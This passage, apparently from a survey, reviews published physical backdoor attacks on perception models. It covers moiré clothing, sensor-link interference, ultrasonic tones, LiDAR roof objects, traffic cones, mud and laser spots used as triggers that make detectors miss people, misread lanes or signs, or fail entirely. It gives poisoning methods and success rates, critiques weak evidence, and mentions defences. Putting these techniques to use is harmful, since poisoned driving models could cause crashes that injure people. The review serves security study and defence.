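Suppose a fabric's stripes repeat 21 times across 20 pixels. Then $f$ is 1.05 and $f_{\text{seen}}$ is 0.05, so the picture contains one broad band every 20 pixels. If the camera moves to half the distance, $f$ falls to 0.525 and the pattern repeats about every two pixels. The same shirt can produce very different patterns as its wearer walks towards the camera, and folds in the cloth change them further.

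In *Moiré Backdoor Attack (MBA)* (2023), Wei, Yu and colleagues used moiré patterns as a trigger against pedestrian detectors. They simulated the patterns on the clothes of people in existing pictures and trained a detector to miss those people. For the physical test, people wore clothes that produce moiré patterns on camera. Wei and colleagues report that the backdoored detector missed them but still found people in ordinary clothes.

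The trigger is less noticeable than a sticker, because a bystander sees only a shirt with a fine texture. But many people own such shirts, so accidental activation could be as much of a problem as it was with hats and headbands in the face-recognition study. Moiré patterns can also fool models that have no backdoor. *Moiré Attack (MA)* (2021) does this by imitating the patterns that appear when a camera photographs an LCD screen. A person in a finely textured shirt might therefore sometimes escape a clean detector too.

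### Interference between the sensor and the processor

Oyama, Okura and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks Triggered by Fault Injection Attack*, disturbed the image as it left the sensor, without changing the scene. Many cameras send images to the processor over a standard link called MIPI, row by row in a fixed order, so the timing of the interference determines where it appears in the picture. A short burst repeated at the same point in each row alters a small block of pixels, which stays in the same place whatever the camera is pointed at.

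This trigger is borderline physical, because the interference occurs after the sensor has turned the light into numbers. But the attacker creates the mark by disturbing a circuit in the camera, and the image then goes through the rest of the processing before it reaches the model.

Those later steps change the mark's appearance, so pasting a plain square onto the training images would not match the images the model receives during an attack. Oyama and colleagues converted pictures of German traffic signs back into approximate raw sensor data, added simulated interference, and processed the result into colour pictures again. They poisoned 2,000 of the 39,209 training images (5.1%) and labelled them as 120 km/h speed limit signs. In simulation, the backdoored model had 94% clean accuracy and a 94% attack success rate.

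Oyama and colleagues then produced the interference on real hardware. They used a small camera to photograph ten test pictures for each of the 43 kinds of sign, with and without the attack. The detailed results give an attack success rate of 91% and a clean accuracy of 83%. The abstract reverses these two figures, and the conclusion gives 92% for attack success. The detailed results are more plausible, since the researchers explain that clean accuracy was lower than in simulation because the position and brightness of the signs varied in the photographs.

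For comparison, they printed pictures that already contained the mark, photographed them with the same camera and got a success rate of only 11%. They conclude that interference is more reliable than a mark in the scene, but their training favoured that result. Every poisoned image had the mark in the same corner, eight pixels wide in a picture 120 pixels across, and photographing a printed page easily shifts it. As in the CIFAR-10 experiments, a backdoor trained on one fixed position easily fails when the trigger moves. The 11% figure is therefore little evidence of how well sticker attacks work when the attacker has trained for movement.

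The attacker also needs access to the camera's wiring. Oyama and colleagues imagine someone who rents a shared car, attaches a device to the wiring and activates it remotely during a later customer's journey. Their experiment used laboratory instruments to time the interference, so it did not test a hidden device in a moving car. They recommend that the sensor attach an authentication code to each image so that the processor could detect changes made in transit.

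### Sound above the range of hearing

Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Hear It?*, used a tone at 21 kHz, just above the limit of human hearing, as a trigger for speech recognition. Many ordinary microphones respond to sound in this range. Whether it survives in the recording depends on the sampling rate, because a digital recording can represent a tone only if

$$f_{\text{sampling}}>2f_{\text{tone}}$$

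Recording a 21 kHz tone therefore takes more than 42,000 samples a second. The common music rate of 44,100 is enough, but speech recognition usually uses 16,000, which captures nothing above 8 kHz. The attack doesn't work at that rate, although some public speech services accept the higher one. A filter that removed frequencies above human hearing would also stop the attack.

The networks learned to recognise single spoken words in one-second clips. Before a clip reaches the network, software divides it into short windows and summarises the energy in each frequency band. The tone adds energy at the top of the range, well away from speech. In their main tests of two convolutional networks, Koffas and colleagues poisoned at most 80 clips, or 0.59% of the training clips in a ten-word version of the task and 0.21% in a 30-word version. The best triggers succeeded close to 100% of the time. Long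 tones worked better than short ones, and splitting a short tone into five pieces spread across the clip worked better than playing it continuously. A third network, which uses an attention mechanism to give some parts of a clip more weight than others, was harder to backdoor.

Clean accuracy barely changed in most cases. The larger convolutional network lost the most on the 30-word task, where its average fell from 95.1% to 93.5% with 80 poisoned clips.

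The dataset probably made the attack easier. Its clips were recorded at 16,000 samples a second, and Koffas and colleagues converted them to 44,100 before adding the tone. Conversion cannot restore frequencies the original recording never captured, so the clean clips contained almost nothing above 8 kHz, and energy near 21 kHz was a reliable sign that a clip was poisoned. Clips recorded at the higher rate would contain some hiss and other high-pitched sound there, which would make the trigger less distinctive.

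For the physical test, they put a backdoored model into an Android app and played the tone through a laptop or home cinema speakers, 15 times in each condition. The tone was quieter than a normal voice at every distance, and they report that it activated the backdoor only in silence because speech drowned it out. The success rate with the laptop was high only when the phone was right beside it, but with the speakers it stayed above 80% up to a metre away.

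In the digital tests, the tone changed how the model classified a spoken word, whereas over the air it made the app report a word when nobody was speaking. A voice-controlled device that detects "off" in an empty room is still a security problem, but the near-perfect rates from the digital tests don't measure this physical attack.

The sampling limit can be avoided because microphones are not perfectly linear. A microphone's output contains a small part proportional to the square of the incoming sound. When two ultrasonic tones are 1 kHz apart, squaring their sum produces a 1 kHz tone, which an ordinary speech recording can capture even though nobody in the room heard it. Koffas and colleagues chose not to use this effect. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) describes an attack by Zheng and colleagues that begins with ultrasonic signals. The poisoned examples contain an imitation of what a microphone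 records when it picks up those signals.

Most later audio attacks use sounds that people can hear but have little reason to suspect. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists birdsong, footsteps and background noise among them. An attack on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, linked everyday sounds to transcriptions the attacker chose. Software that detects speech weakened the attack, because the trigger was not part of the speech. Other attacks use a property of the voice itself as the trigger, such as a change in pitch or speaking rate, which a filter for background sounds will not remove.

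### Extra points in a LiDAR scan

Attacks on LiDAR again use physical objects as triggers, but LiDAR records objects as points instead of a camera image. The scanner sends out laser pulses and records each reflection as a point with a three-dimensional position and a strength. An attacker would have to change a car's shape or surface to alter the points it already produces, so it is easier to put something on the car, which adds a new cluster of points.

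Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, made a detector overlook a car with an object on its roof. A self-driving car behind it could then run into it. They chose the roof because other parts of the car would not block the scanner's view of the object. To find the best place on the roof, the attacker trains a separate detector of the same design and solves:

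$$\max_{\tau_c}\sum_{x\in S_t} D\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x-v+v')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(\tau_c,v_c)<\epsilon$$

Here $\tau_c$ is the position of the object and $v_c$ is the centre of the car. The scan $x$ contains the car's points $v$, and $x-v+v'$ is the same scan with the object added to the car. The function $f_\theta$ gives the detector's internal description of the car, and $D$ measures how much the object changes it. The sum covers many scans, $S_t$, so that the position works in different surroundings, and the limit $\epsilon$ keeps the object on the roof. The attacker looks for the position where the object changes the car's description most, because a larger change should be easier for the victim's model to learn.

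In the poisoned scans, the attacker adds the object to some of the cars and deletes the boxes that label them. The detector then learns that a car with this object is not a car. Someone checking the data could notice the missing boxes, so Zhang and colleagues also designed a stealthier version. They attached the trigger to clusters of points that the detector represents much as it represents a car but that don't look like cars to a person, which let them keep the boxes on all real cars.

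The first tests of the attack placed simulated spheres in recorded scans from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and used a detector called PIXOR and the version of the attack that deletes boxes. With 14% of the training scans poisoned, the detector missed 71% of the target cars when the sphere was 40 cm across, 85% at 60 cm and 92% at 80 cm. When the sphere was at a random place on the roof, it missed 53%, 60% and 74%. On clean scans, the share of cars detected was 1 to 7 percentage points lower than for a detector without the backdoor.

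These rates count every target car the detector missed, including any it would have missed without the sphere, so they somewhat overstate the trigger's effect. The attack also used a large amount of poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues started with 3,187 clean scans, so a 14% poisoned share of the combined set meant adding about 520 poisoned scans. They also tested the attack with real objects on a LiDAR detection system and report that the success rate remained high.

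Later researchers disagree about how practical LiDAR triggers are. *BadFusion* (2024) calls them easy to detect and impractical in the real world. It targets systems that combine LiDAR with cameras, and puts the trigger in the camera image to change 3D object detection. *Mirage* (2026) still uses LiDAR but labels its poisoned scans correctly, so a reviewer would not find the missing boxes that could reveal the simpler 2022 attack.

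*MOBA* (2025) focuses on the physical weakness of earlier triggers, which often produced too few points to work reliably from different angles and distances. Fewer laser pulses hit a distant object, and a dark or slanted surface may reflect too little light to register. MOBA therefore models how strongly a material reflects laser light in each direction. It uses this model to simulate the trigger in the poisoned scans, so that a real object made of the same material should produce similar points when scanned on the road.

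## Backdoors in lane detection and object detection on the road, 2022 to 2024

The LiDAR attacks hid a car from a detector. From 2022, researchers also tested physical backdoors in the camera models that find lane markings and road users. These models locate things in a picture rather than give the whole picture one label, so the attacker has to choose what kind of wrong output to cause, and researchers have to decide how wrong it must be to count as a success.

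### Lines and boxes instead of labels

A lane detector describes each lane boundary as a list of points in the image. Some models classify every pixel as boundary or not, some predict the boundary's position in each row, some fit a polynomial curve, and some adjust lines from a fixed set of candidates. The attacker poisons the training data by drawing a false line on the picture instead of giving it a false label.

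An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. It can miss an object, put a box where there is nothing, or give a correctly placed box the wrong class. A trigger may affect one box or every box in the image.

Movement makes the attack harder, because the trigger's size and angle in the image keep changing as the car approaches. The face-recognition studies mostly used still photographs, where one error was enough for the attack to succeed. A driving system processes many frames a second and combines them, so an error in one frame may not affect the car.

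### Two traffic cones

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) used two traffic cones as the trigger, one upright and one lying next to it, in the neighbouring lane close to the boundary. They found no examples of this arrangement in common traffic datasets, so ordinary roadworks should rarely activate the backdoor. However, they report no test with cones in other positions. They assume an attacker who sells or annotates driving data but does not control training or know which kind of lane detector the developer will use.

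In the simpler version of the attack, the attacker inserts the cones into a training picture and redraws a lane boundary so that it bends the wrong way. Someone who checks the annotations could notice the false line. Han and colleagues therefore designed a second version with correct annotations, which exploits the way developers shrink large pictures before training. The attacker changes a full-size picture slightly, so that it looks normal at full size but turns into a different picture when software shrinks it:

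$$\min_{s_0^*}\;\|s_0^*-s_0\|_2+\|\operatorname{scale}(s_0^*)-s_1^t\|_2$$

Here $s_0$ is an ordinary picture, for example of a right turn, and $s_1^t$ is a small picture of a left turn with the cones. The attacker puts $s_0^*$ into the dataset. The first term keeps $s_0^*$ close to the ordinary picture, and the second makes its shrunken version resemble the left turn with cones. A reviewer who opens the file sees a right turn, no cones and a correct annotation. The model trains on the shrunken version, which shows a left turn with cones but is annotated as a right turn.

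This version works only if the attacker knows how the developer shrinks pictures. Of the 21 open-source lane detectors that Han and colleagues examined, 20 used one of four common shrinking functions, so an attacker could prepare some pictures for each function. A developer who looked at the pictures after shrinking them would see the cones.

Han and colleagues measured the result as an angle:

$$\alpha=\arccos\frac{\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\cdot\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}}{\|\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\|\,\|\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}\|}$$

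$P_s$ is the vehicle's position, $P_g$ is the point where the true lane ends in the picture, and $P_t$ is where the predicted lane ends. A perfect prediction gives an angle of zero degrees. The training set had 3,626 pictures from TuSimple, a public collection, and each test used 50 pictures with the cones. The table gives the average angle in degrees for four lane detectors.

| Lane detector | No backdoor | False annotations, 20 pictures | False annotations, 100 pictures | Correct annotations, left turn to right | Correct annotations, right turn to left |
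|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2 | 22.3 | 24.6 | 26.8 | 34.9 |
| LaneATT | 0.9 | 24.6 | 25.4 | 21.3 | 22.4 |
| UltraFast | 0.8 | 15.8 | 20.8 | 30.3 | 23.3 |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 21.5 | 21.3 |

Twenty poisoned pictures, or 0.55% of the training set, had nearly the same effect as 100. On pictures without cones, the average error hardly changed. Some angles in the last two columns are larger, but this doesn't prove that correct annotations make the attack stronger, because the version with correct annotations also used different pictures and aimed to reverse a turn.

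Han and colleagues claim in their introduction that the attack succeeds about 96% of the time with less than 3% of the data poisoned, but none of the results tables contains this figure. They calculate a success rate in the appendix and describe it as very low. They explain that the calculation covers every lane boundary in the picture, while their attack moves only the boundaries of the car's own lane. This explanation is reasonable, but it leaves average angles as the main evidence, and the average can be high even when many attacks fail.

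Han and colleagues also tested the attack on two real vehicles, a small unmanned ground vehicle and a Baidu Apollo development car, in a parking area and on a normal road. The backdoored models misplaced the lane with the cones at several distances from the camera. On the ground vehicle, the model mistook a right turn for a left turn, and the vehicle steered left and hit roadside trees. They describe a swerve only for the ground vehicle and don't report how many runs they did, so the test shows that real cones can cause a steering error but not how often this happens.

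### Mud, changing viewpoints and weather

In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) objected that the cone attack's trigger had a fixed shape and position, even though a moving car would see it from many angles. The trigger for their attack, BadLANE, is a scattering of brown pixels that has no fixed shape and resembles mud on the road or dirt on the lens.

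The researchers collected shades of brown from pictures of mud and scattered pixels of those colours over each poisoned picture, in a random irregular shape and at a random place. As with the randomly moved square on CIFAR-10, the model has to respond to what stays the same, here a sufficient amount of brown.

Rain, shadow and strong sunlight also change the colour of mud. To prepare the backdoor for these conditions, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a second network to generate trigger patterns, using this loss:

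$$\mathcal{L}=D(x+t_m,\;x+t_e)-\lambda\,D(x+t_m,\;x)$$

Here $x$ is a clean picture, $t_e$ is mud under one simulated condition, such as rain, and $t_m$ is the generated pattern. $D$ is the squared distance between a clean lane detector's internal representations of two pictures. The first term makes the detector's representation of the generated pattern similar to its representation of mud under the simulated condition. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps that representation different from the one for a clean picture. Training the generator on many pictures and conditions produces patterns that combine information about different kinds of weather. Most poisoned pictures contain these patterns, and a few contain mud under simulated weather.

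Zhang, Liu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the TuSimple training images and tried four attacks, meant to make all lanes disappear, shift them sideways, rotate them or straighten curves. They tested each attack on unchanged images and under eight simulated changes to the trigger's position, shape, size or viewpoint, or to the light or weather. The next table gives their scores in per cent, averaged over four lane detectors and all these conditions.

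| Aim | Two cones | BadLANE |
|---|---|---|
| Make lanes disappear | 40.5 | 94.6 |
| Shift lanes sideways | 70.3 | 90.7 |
| Rotate lanes | 76.5 | 86.5 |
| Straighten curves | 92.2 | 92.4 |

The abstract reports an average gain of 25.15 percentage points for BadLANE. This is the mean over the four aims, whose gains range from 0.45 to 61.16 points, and it is measured against the average of three older attacks instead of the best one.

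The scores for moving lanes also need careful interpretation because they measure the share of lane points that land within 20 pixels of the attacker's false line. A correct prediction of a nearly straight lane scores well on "straightening" without any backdoor, which probably explains why all the attacks did about equally well on it. For the sideways shift, the weakest scores were about 51 to 53%, and a plain white square scored about 53% on PolyLaneNet in every condition, including the unchanged pictures. A backdoor that did nothing would therefore probably score about 50%. BadLANE's 90.7% is still a clear improvement on that, but the cone attack's 70.3% overstates its effect.

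BadLANE's advantage over the cones appeared almost entirely when conditions changed. On LaneATT, the two attacks scored about the same in unchanged images, with 94.2% for the cones and 94.4% for BadLANE. When the trigger moved, the cones' score fell to 55.3% and BadLANE's to 86.5%. In simulated sunlight, the cones scored 51.4% and BadLANE scored 92.0%.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also removed parts of their method to measure each one's contribution. On LaneATT, a fixed brown square scored 71.3% when its position, shape, viewpoint or size changed, while shapeless mud without the generated patterns scored 92.3%. Adding the patterns barely changed that figure but raised the score under different light and weather from 83.1% to 93.1%. On two of the other detectors, the patterns slightly lowered the score for changes in viewpoint.

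The physical test used a backdoored LaneATT model on a small robot that drove along a straight indoor track at 1 km/h. A run counted as a success if the robot left its lane, and there were 20 runs for each combination of condition and camera or lighting set-up. The robot left its lane in 18 or 19 of 20 runs with mud stickers on the track, 15 to 17 with dirt on the lens, and one or two with neither. These are better counts than Han and colleagues give, and they measure movement. But a simple program steered the robot directly from the predicted lane, and a car on a road travels much faster and uses more information.

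The model also responded to pictures of mud that had not appeared in training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues present this as a strength, which it is for an attacker who wants a trigger that is easy to reproduce. But ordinary mud on a farm road could also activate the backdoor, much as hats and headbands activated the bandana backdoor.

In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) retested BadLANE and the cone attack on CULane, a harder dataset with many city scenes. BadLANE scored lower than the cone attack on all four detectors, by about nine percentage points on two and less than one on the others. They did not repeat the changes in weather and viewpoint for which BadLANE was designed, and they were comparing it with a competing method of their own.

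DBALD looks for the part of the road where a change most affects the lane detector, then uses an image generator to draw mud or a cone there. The physical test used photographs of real cones, taken by day and night in four closed-road settings, and no vehicle was driven. The attack scored 57% on 100 photographs, compared with 74% in the digital test with the same aim. A plain white square scored 47% in that digital test, so if the photographs were scored the same way, 57% may not be far above what a weak backdoor would reach.

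### Flooding and blinding an object detector

Early physical backdoors in object detectors hid one person at a time. In *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), the trigger was a T-shirt bought online, and the detector missed the person wearing it up to 100% of the time in most indoor, outdoor and crowded scenes. *TransCAB* (2022) describes an attack that also uses a T-shirt as the trigger and leaves the training images correctly annotated.

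*Detector Collapse*, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), describes an attack meant to disable the whole detector with one object anywhere in view. The Sponge version floods the output with false boxes, and the Blinding version makes the detector miss everything. Both assume that the attacker controls the entire training process, which is a much stronger assumption than that a data supplier can slip in a few poisoned pictures.

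The attack changes the training loss and leaves the annotations alone. The detector is trained to detect objects correctly in clean pictures and to perform badly when the trigger is present. Many detectors first estimate how likely each region is to contain any object. Sponge raises that estimate across the picture, so that even empty road and sky produce candidate boxes. It also aims to raise the boxes' confidence, because detectors discard uncertain ones. Detectors also delete boxes that overlap heavily, so Sponge makes the boxes smaller to reduce the overlap. Blinding lowers the estimate everywhere and spreads the class probabilities evenly, so that the detector discards the remaining boxes as too uncertain.

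Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured the damage to two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, using mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. On clean pictures from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, a normal YOLOv5 scored 35.3, and the versions with the Sponge and Blinding backdoors scored 34.5 and 34.1. With a pasted trigger covering one sixty-fourth of the picture, the backdoored versions' scores fell to 2.1 and 8.5.

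Sponge also slowed the detector, because sorting through so many boxes takes time. On a fast graphics card, the processing time per picture rose from 5 to 114 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 centimetres in 5 milliseconds and about 1.6 metres in 114. The delay could matter even if later software removed every false box.

The physical test covered distances from 1 to 5 metres and angles from 15 to 165 degrees, with 100 frames recorded at each of five positions per variable. Fixed patterns, such as a chessboard, were unstable triggers. Another model was then trained on pictures in which an image generator had drawn many slightly different basketballs, and a real basketball was used as the trigger. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the attack worked with YOLOv5.

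| Trigger | Average over angles | Average over distances | Two most oblique angles | Farthest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard pattern | 51.6 | 34.7 | 16.6 and 15.4 | 0 |
| Fixed picture of a basketball | 47.9 | 37.6 | 15.0 and 14.3 | 0 |
| Random pattern | 26.7 | 27.3 | 4.7 and 5.7 | 0 |
| Real basketball, varied training | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 and 60.0 | 40.5 |

Zhang, Hu and colleagues credit the varied training. That probably helped, as it did for stickers and glasses in earlier studies, but the object also changed. Viewed at 15 degrees to its surface, a flat pattern looks about a quarter as wide as it does from the front, while a ball looks equally wide from every side. Testing a real basketball on the model trained with fixed triggers would have separated the two explanations.

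Five metres is also very close for a car, which covers that distance in about a third of a second at 50 km/h. At the farthest position, the real ball already worked in fewer than half the frames. The results support the claim that a real object can disable a detector at short range, but they do not show that it would work early enough to affect braking. A basketball is also a risky choice for an attacker who wants to avoid accidental activation, because balls sometimes roll into the street, occasionally followed by a child.

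### Traffic itself as the trigger

A trigger can be a driving condition rather than an object. In *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied a backdoor that activates when the speeds of two cars and the gap between them reach certain values. The attacker drives the car in front. When the trigger condition occurs, the self-driving car behind accelerates into it, and the attacker claims on the insurance.

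The controller receives speeds and a distance instead of images. In a real car, sensors would measure these, so the trigger would still be physical. Earlier work had found such triggers by trial and error in simulation. Li and colleagues studied which ordinary traffic conditions would let an attacker reach a trigger just by controlling the speed of the front car.

They describe a traffic state by the self-driving car's speed $v$, the front car's speed $v_f$ and the gap $d$. With a one-second attack and the acceleration they chose, the trigger condition is approximately:

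$$v_f+d-v-0.5\leq 0$$

Speeds are in metres per second and the gap is in metres. In one simulated attack, the self-driving car travelled at about 4 metres per second and the front car at about 2, with a gap of about 2.2 metres. The left-hand side is then $2+2.2-4-0.5=-0.3$, so the condition holds.

A backwards reachable set contains all the states from which the attacker can produce the trigger within a given time using permitted driving. Calculating it requires predicting how the self-driving car will respond, but a learned controller has no simple equation of motion, so Li and colleagues fitted an approximation to simulated data. It replaces the three variables with ten products of them, such as $v^3$ and $v^2d$, and a linear model can predict fairly well how these products change over time. They could then work backwards from the trigger condition to calculate what the front car should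 do.

The method was tested in a traffic simulator, on a single-lane ring road 230 metres long with 21 vehicles. The attacker reached the trigger from over 99% of 1,000 random starting states. When the attacker had ten seconds, braking very gently, at 0.07 metres per second squared, and then holding a steady speed was enough.

But Li and colleagues drew all 1,000 starting states from the sets their method had already marked as reachable. The 99% therefore shows that their predictions were accurate. It is not the probability that an attacker could activate the backdoor from a random moment in traffic, which depends on how often traffic enters those sets.

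The trigger state in the example is also dangerous without the backdoor. With a gap of 2.2 metres closing at 2 metres per second, the cars would collide in just over a second unless one of them changed speed. Normal driving can lead to that state, but a careful controller would already be braking. The backdoor makes the car accelerate when it most needs to slow down. Li and colleagues suggest that a defender could use the same calculation to keep the car in states from which it cannot reach a trigger, although the defender would first have to know or guess the trigger.

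*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) uses the paths of several surrounding vehicles as the trigger. Its training data also includes similar paths that should not activate the backdoor, to make accidental activation less likely.

### From a wrong output to a dangerous manoeuvre

A wrong lane line or a missing bounding box causes harm only if the rest of the driving system acts on it. Software after the detector tracks objects across frames, plans a path, and controls steering and brakes, and each of these steps can correct the error or make it worse.

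Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured this gap for stop signs. They used adversarial examples, but the software after the detector would respond the same way to a sign hidden by a backdoor. They filmed printed attack signs from 45 down to 4 metres, recorded how often each of four detectors found them, and used these rates in a closed-loop driving simulation. The best attack hid the sign in 71% of cases on average, but the simulated car did not cross the stop line in any test at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour.

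The sign was hardest to detect at long range, before the car had to brake. In one attack, the detector still found the sign 90.4% of the time at 15 to 20 metres, and the car needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour. If misses are independent, a miss rate of 9.6% per frame gives less than one chance in 100,000 of missing the sign in five consecutive frames. The tracking software found the sign in time and kept it in memory. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the car's braking distance, the rate of violations rose by around 70%, so tracking does not protect a car from an attacker who takes it into account.

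A backdoor could work better than these stickers if it hid the sign in nearly every frame at the right distance, though it may still fail against commercial systems. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that existing attacks on unmodified models worked every time against some functions of commercial sign-recognition systems but much less often overall, probably in part because many of those systems store the location of each sign they detect.

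*Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) describes perception errors that look harmless on common measures but still cause a simulated car to fail. A low attack success rate in a detector test therefore does not prove that the car would be safe.

Lane detection errors probably affect steering more directly than a missed stop sign affects braking, because the car follows the predicted lane continuously. In *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), a shadow attack on models without backdoors made a real vehicle with a Comma 3X driver-assistance device leave its lane. This result makes the swerve that Han and colleagues reported more plausible, although their evidence is thin.

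The studies in this table measured different parts of the chain from image to movement.

| Study | Wrong model output | Effect on movement |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Lane angle in pictures | Ground vehicle hit trees, no run count |
| BadLANE | Lane points in pictures | Indoor robot left its lane, 180 runs in total |
| Liao and colleagues | Lane points in pictures, 100 photographs of real cones | Not measured |
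| Detector Collapse | Boxes, processing time, frames of real objects | Not measured |
| Li and colleagues | Not applicable, no camera model | Simulated collisions |
| Wang and colleagues (no backdoor) | Stop signs missed on a real road | Simulated stop-line violations |

The more recent *BadDreamer* (2026) describes a backdoor in a model that predicts future driving video. When a particular rider was in view, a clean system planned to move left, but the backdoored one planned to continue straight ahead. The experiment measured planned paths. It did not measure collisions in a simulation where the car's movements change what it sees next.

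### Evidence from vehicles in ordinary use

Researchers ran all the vehicle tests described here on closed sites, indoor tracks or selected roads, or in simulation. Han and colleagues support their concern about backdoors in driving with a warning from IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, rather than a case from the road. The papers on BadLANE, Detector Collapse and the traffic-state trigger don't describe a confirmed attack on a deployed vehicle either. Liao and colleagues cite a news report of a fatal Xiaomi SU7 crash when discussing the reliability of lane detection, but do not attribute the crash to a backdoor.

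This is weak evidence about whether such attacks have happened, because a successful one could be hard to recognise. After a crash, investigators might find that the car's system had detected the lane incorrectly, which also happens without an attack. To identify a backdoor, they would need the camera recording and a copy of the model, and they would have to suspect that two roadside cones had caused the error. If the recording survived, they could remove the cones from the images and check whether the predicted lane was then correct.

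## Laser spots on traffic signs, 2024 to 2025

In LaserGuider, Xu and colleagues used a spot of coloured light from a laser pointer as the trigger. The attacker can switch it on as the car approaches and off once it has passed, without having to place and later remove an object such as a traffic cone or sticker. The paper appeared online in December 2024 and was presented at a security conference in June 2025.

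### The trouble with stickers

Xu and colleagues object to stickers because an attacker must touch the sign to apply one, which is difficult if the sign is high on a pole. The sticker stays in view until someone removes it, so people may notice it before the attack or find it afterwards. An attacker who wants to use several signs in succession must also prepare each one in advance.

These objections matter less in face recognition when attackers only want to pass as someone else, because they can wear the trigger themselves. They matter more when attackers want the system to stop recognising other people, who are unlikely to wear it.

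A sticker also affects every passing car whose model has the backdoor. *L-HAWK* (Liu, 2025) raises the same objection to adversarial patches on models without a backdoor. A laser reduces this problem but does not remove it. If a car's camera has to capture the spot while the car drives at 50 km/h from 30 metres to 5 metres from the sign, the laser must stay on for about 1.8 seconds. Any other car running the same model with the sign in view during that time will also capture the spot.

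### Lasers against models without a backdoor

The complaints about touching the sign and leaving the sticker in view go back to Duan, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laser Beam*. Their method, AdvLB, needs no poisoned training data. It treats the beam as a straight line across the picture, with a colour, an angle, a position, a width and a brightness. The attacker looks for the line that makes the model least confident in the correct answer:

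$$\min_{\theta}\; f_y(x+l_\theta)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ is its correct label, $\theta$ describes the beam, $l_\theta$ is an image of that beam, and $f_y$ is the model's confidence in the correct label. The search makes a random change to the beam, keeps the change if the confidence falls, and stops when the model gives a wrong label. The search can get stuck, so it starts again with a different beam, up to 200 times. In a simulation with 1,000 everyday pictures that a ResNet50 network had classified correctly, a single start succeeded on 72.8% of them. With 200 starts, the attack succeeded on 95.1% and needed an average of 834 queries to the model.

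Duan and colleagues then used real lasers. Indoors, they aimed at a banana, a conch and a stop sign in front of a black background, and every attack worked. Outdoors, 77.43% of their attacks on a stop sign worked, though they don't say how many photographs this figure covers. They acknowledge that the method is still limited in a changing scene.

Any wrong label counted as a success, and the label depended on the beam and the object. A yellow beam made the model label a king snake as corn, and a red one made it label a radio as a space heater. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label for a sign would have to find a beam that produces it, then reproduce that beam accurately on the real sign. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the wrong label before training, and a laser spot similar to those in the training data should be enough to trigger it.

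Duan and colleagues also found that adding random beams to half of the training pictures partly defended against the attack, lowering its success rate from 95.1% to 77.2% and roughly tripling the number of queries it needed. Accuracy on ordinary pictures rose slightly, from 78.19% to 78.40%. *Laser Guard* (2025) describes a separate detector that filters out about 70 to 75% of laser-based adversarial examples on street signs.

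AdvLB is mainly a threat in poor light. In *Adversarial Laser Spot*, Hu (2022) used laser spots instead of beams and claimed the first light-based physical attack that works in daytime. Like AdvLB, the attack uses no poisoned data.

### Drawn spots for training, real ones for the test

Xu and colleagues took their pictures from TT100K, a public collection of street pictures from China with a box around each traffic sign. They cut out the signs and dropped every type with fewer than 16 training pictures, which left 66 types, 16,130 training pictures and 7,969 test pictures. They drew a laser spot on copies of 5% of the training pictures and labelled those copies "stop and yield". The victim model was ResNet-34, a standard image classifier.

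The researchers found no public photographs of signs with real laser spots, so they took their own. In city streets, one person aimed the laser at a sign from more than 30 metres away while another photographed it with a phone. The resulting dataset, LaserMark, covers 32 types of sign. It contains 676 photographs of signs with a laser spot (235 red, 224 green and 217 blue) and 158 of signs without one. The red and green spots are round, and the blue ones are rectangular.

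A laser spot is easier to imitate than most physical triggers. It lies flat on the sign and has little detail, so a coloured disc or rectangle is a reasonable copy. Glasses are harder to copy because they have frames and lenses, and their shape in the picture changes as the head turns. This may be one reason Chen and colleagues needed some real photographs in their poisoned data as well as pasted glasses.

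The attacker still has to decide how large and how opaque the drawn spot should be, where to put it, and whether to make its centre brighter. Xu and colleagues define size relative to the sign:

$$K=\frac{\max(w,h)}{S}$$

Here $w$ and $h$ are the width and height of the box around the sign, and $S$ is the radius of a round spot or half the length of a rectangular one. A larger $K$ means a smaller spot, and in a square picture a round spot covers $\pi/K^2$ of the area. Xu and colleagues tried whole-number values of $K$ from 2 to 14, so their round spots would cover from about 79% down to about 1.6% of such a picture. They also tried 17 levels of opacity, central and random positions, and spots with and without a bright centre.

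Testing every combination of the four properties would mean training 884 models for each colour. Xu and colleagues instead trained a baseline model with a first guess for each property, then changed one property at a time and measured how much the attack success rate changed. Position had the largest effect for all three colours, followed by size, opacity and the bright centre. They chose the best value for each property in that order and kept it while testing the next. The published procedure needs 39 models for each colour, five to find the order and 34 to choose the values.

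The search changes only the spots drawn in the training data, not the real spots in the LaserMark photographs, although Xu and colleagues call it optimising the laser's parameters.

### What size, opacity, position and a bright centre do

At first, every drawn spot was in the centre of its sign. The ResNet-34 models kept a clean accuracy above 95%, but fewer than 40% of the real laser photographs activated the backdoor. Moving each drawn spot to a random place raised the attack's success rate for all three colours.

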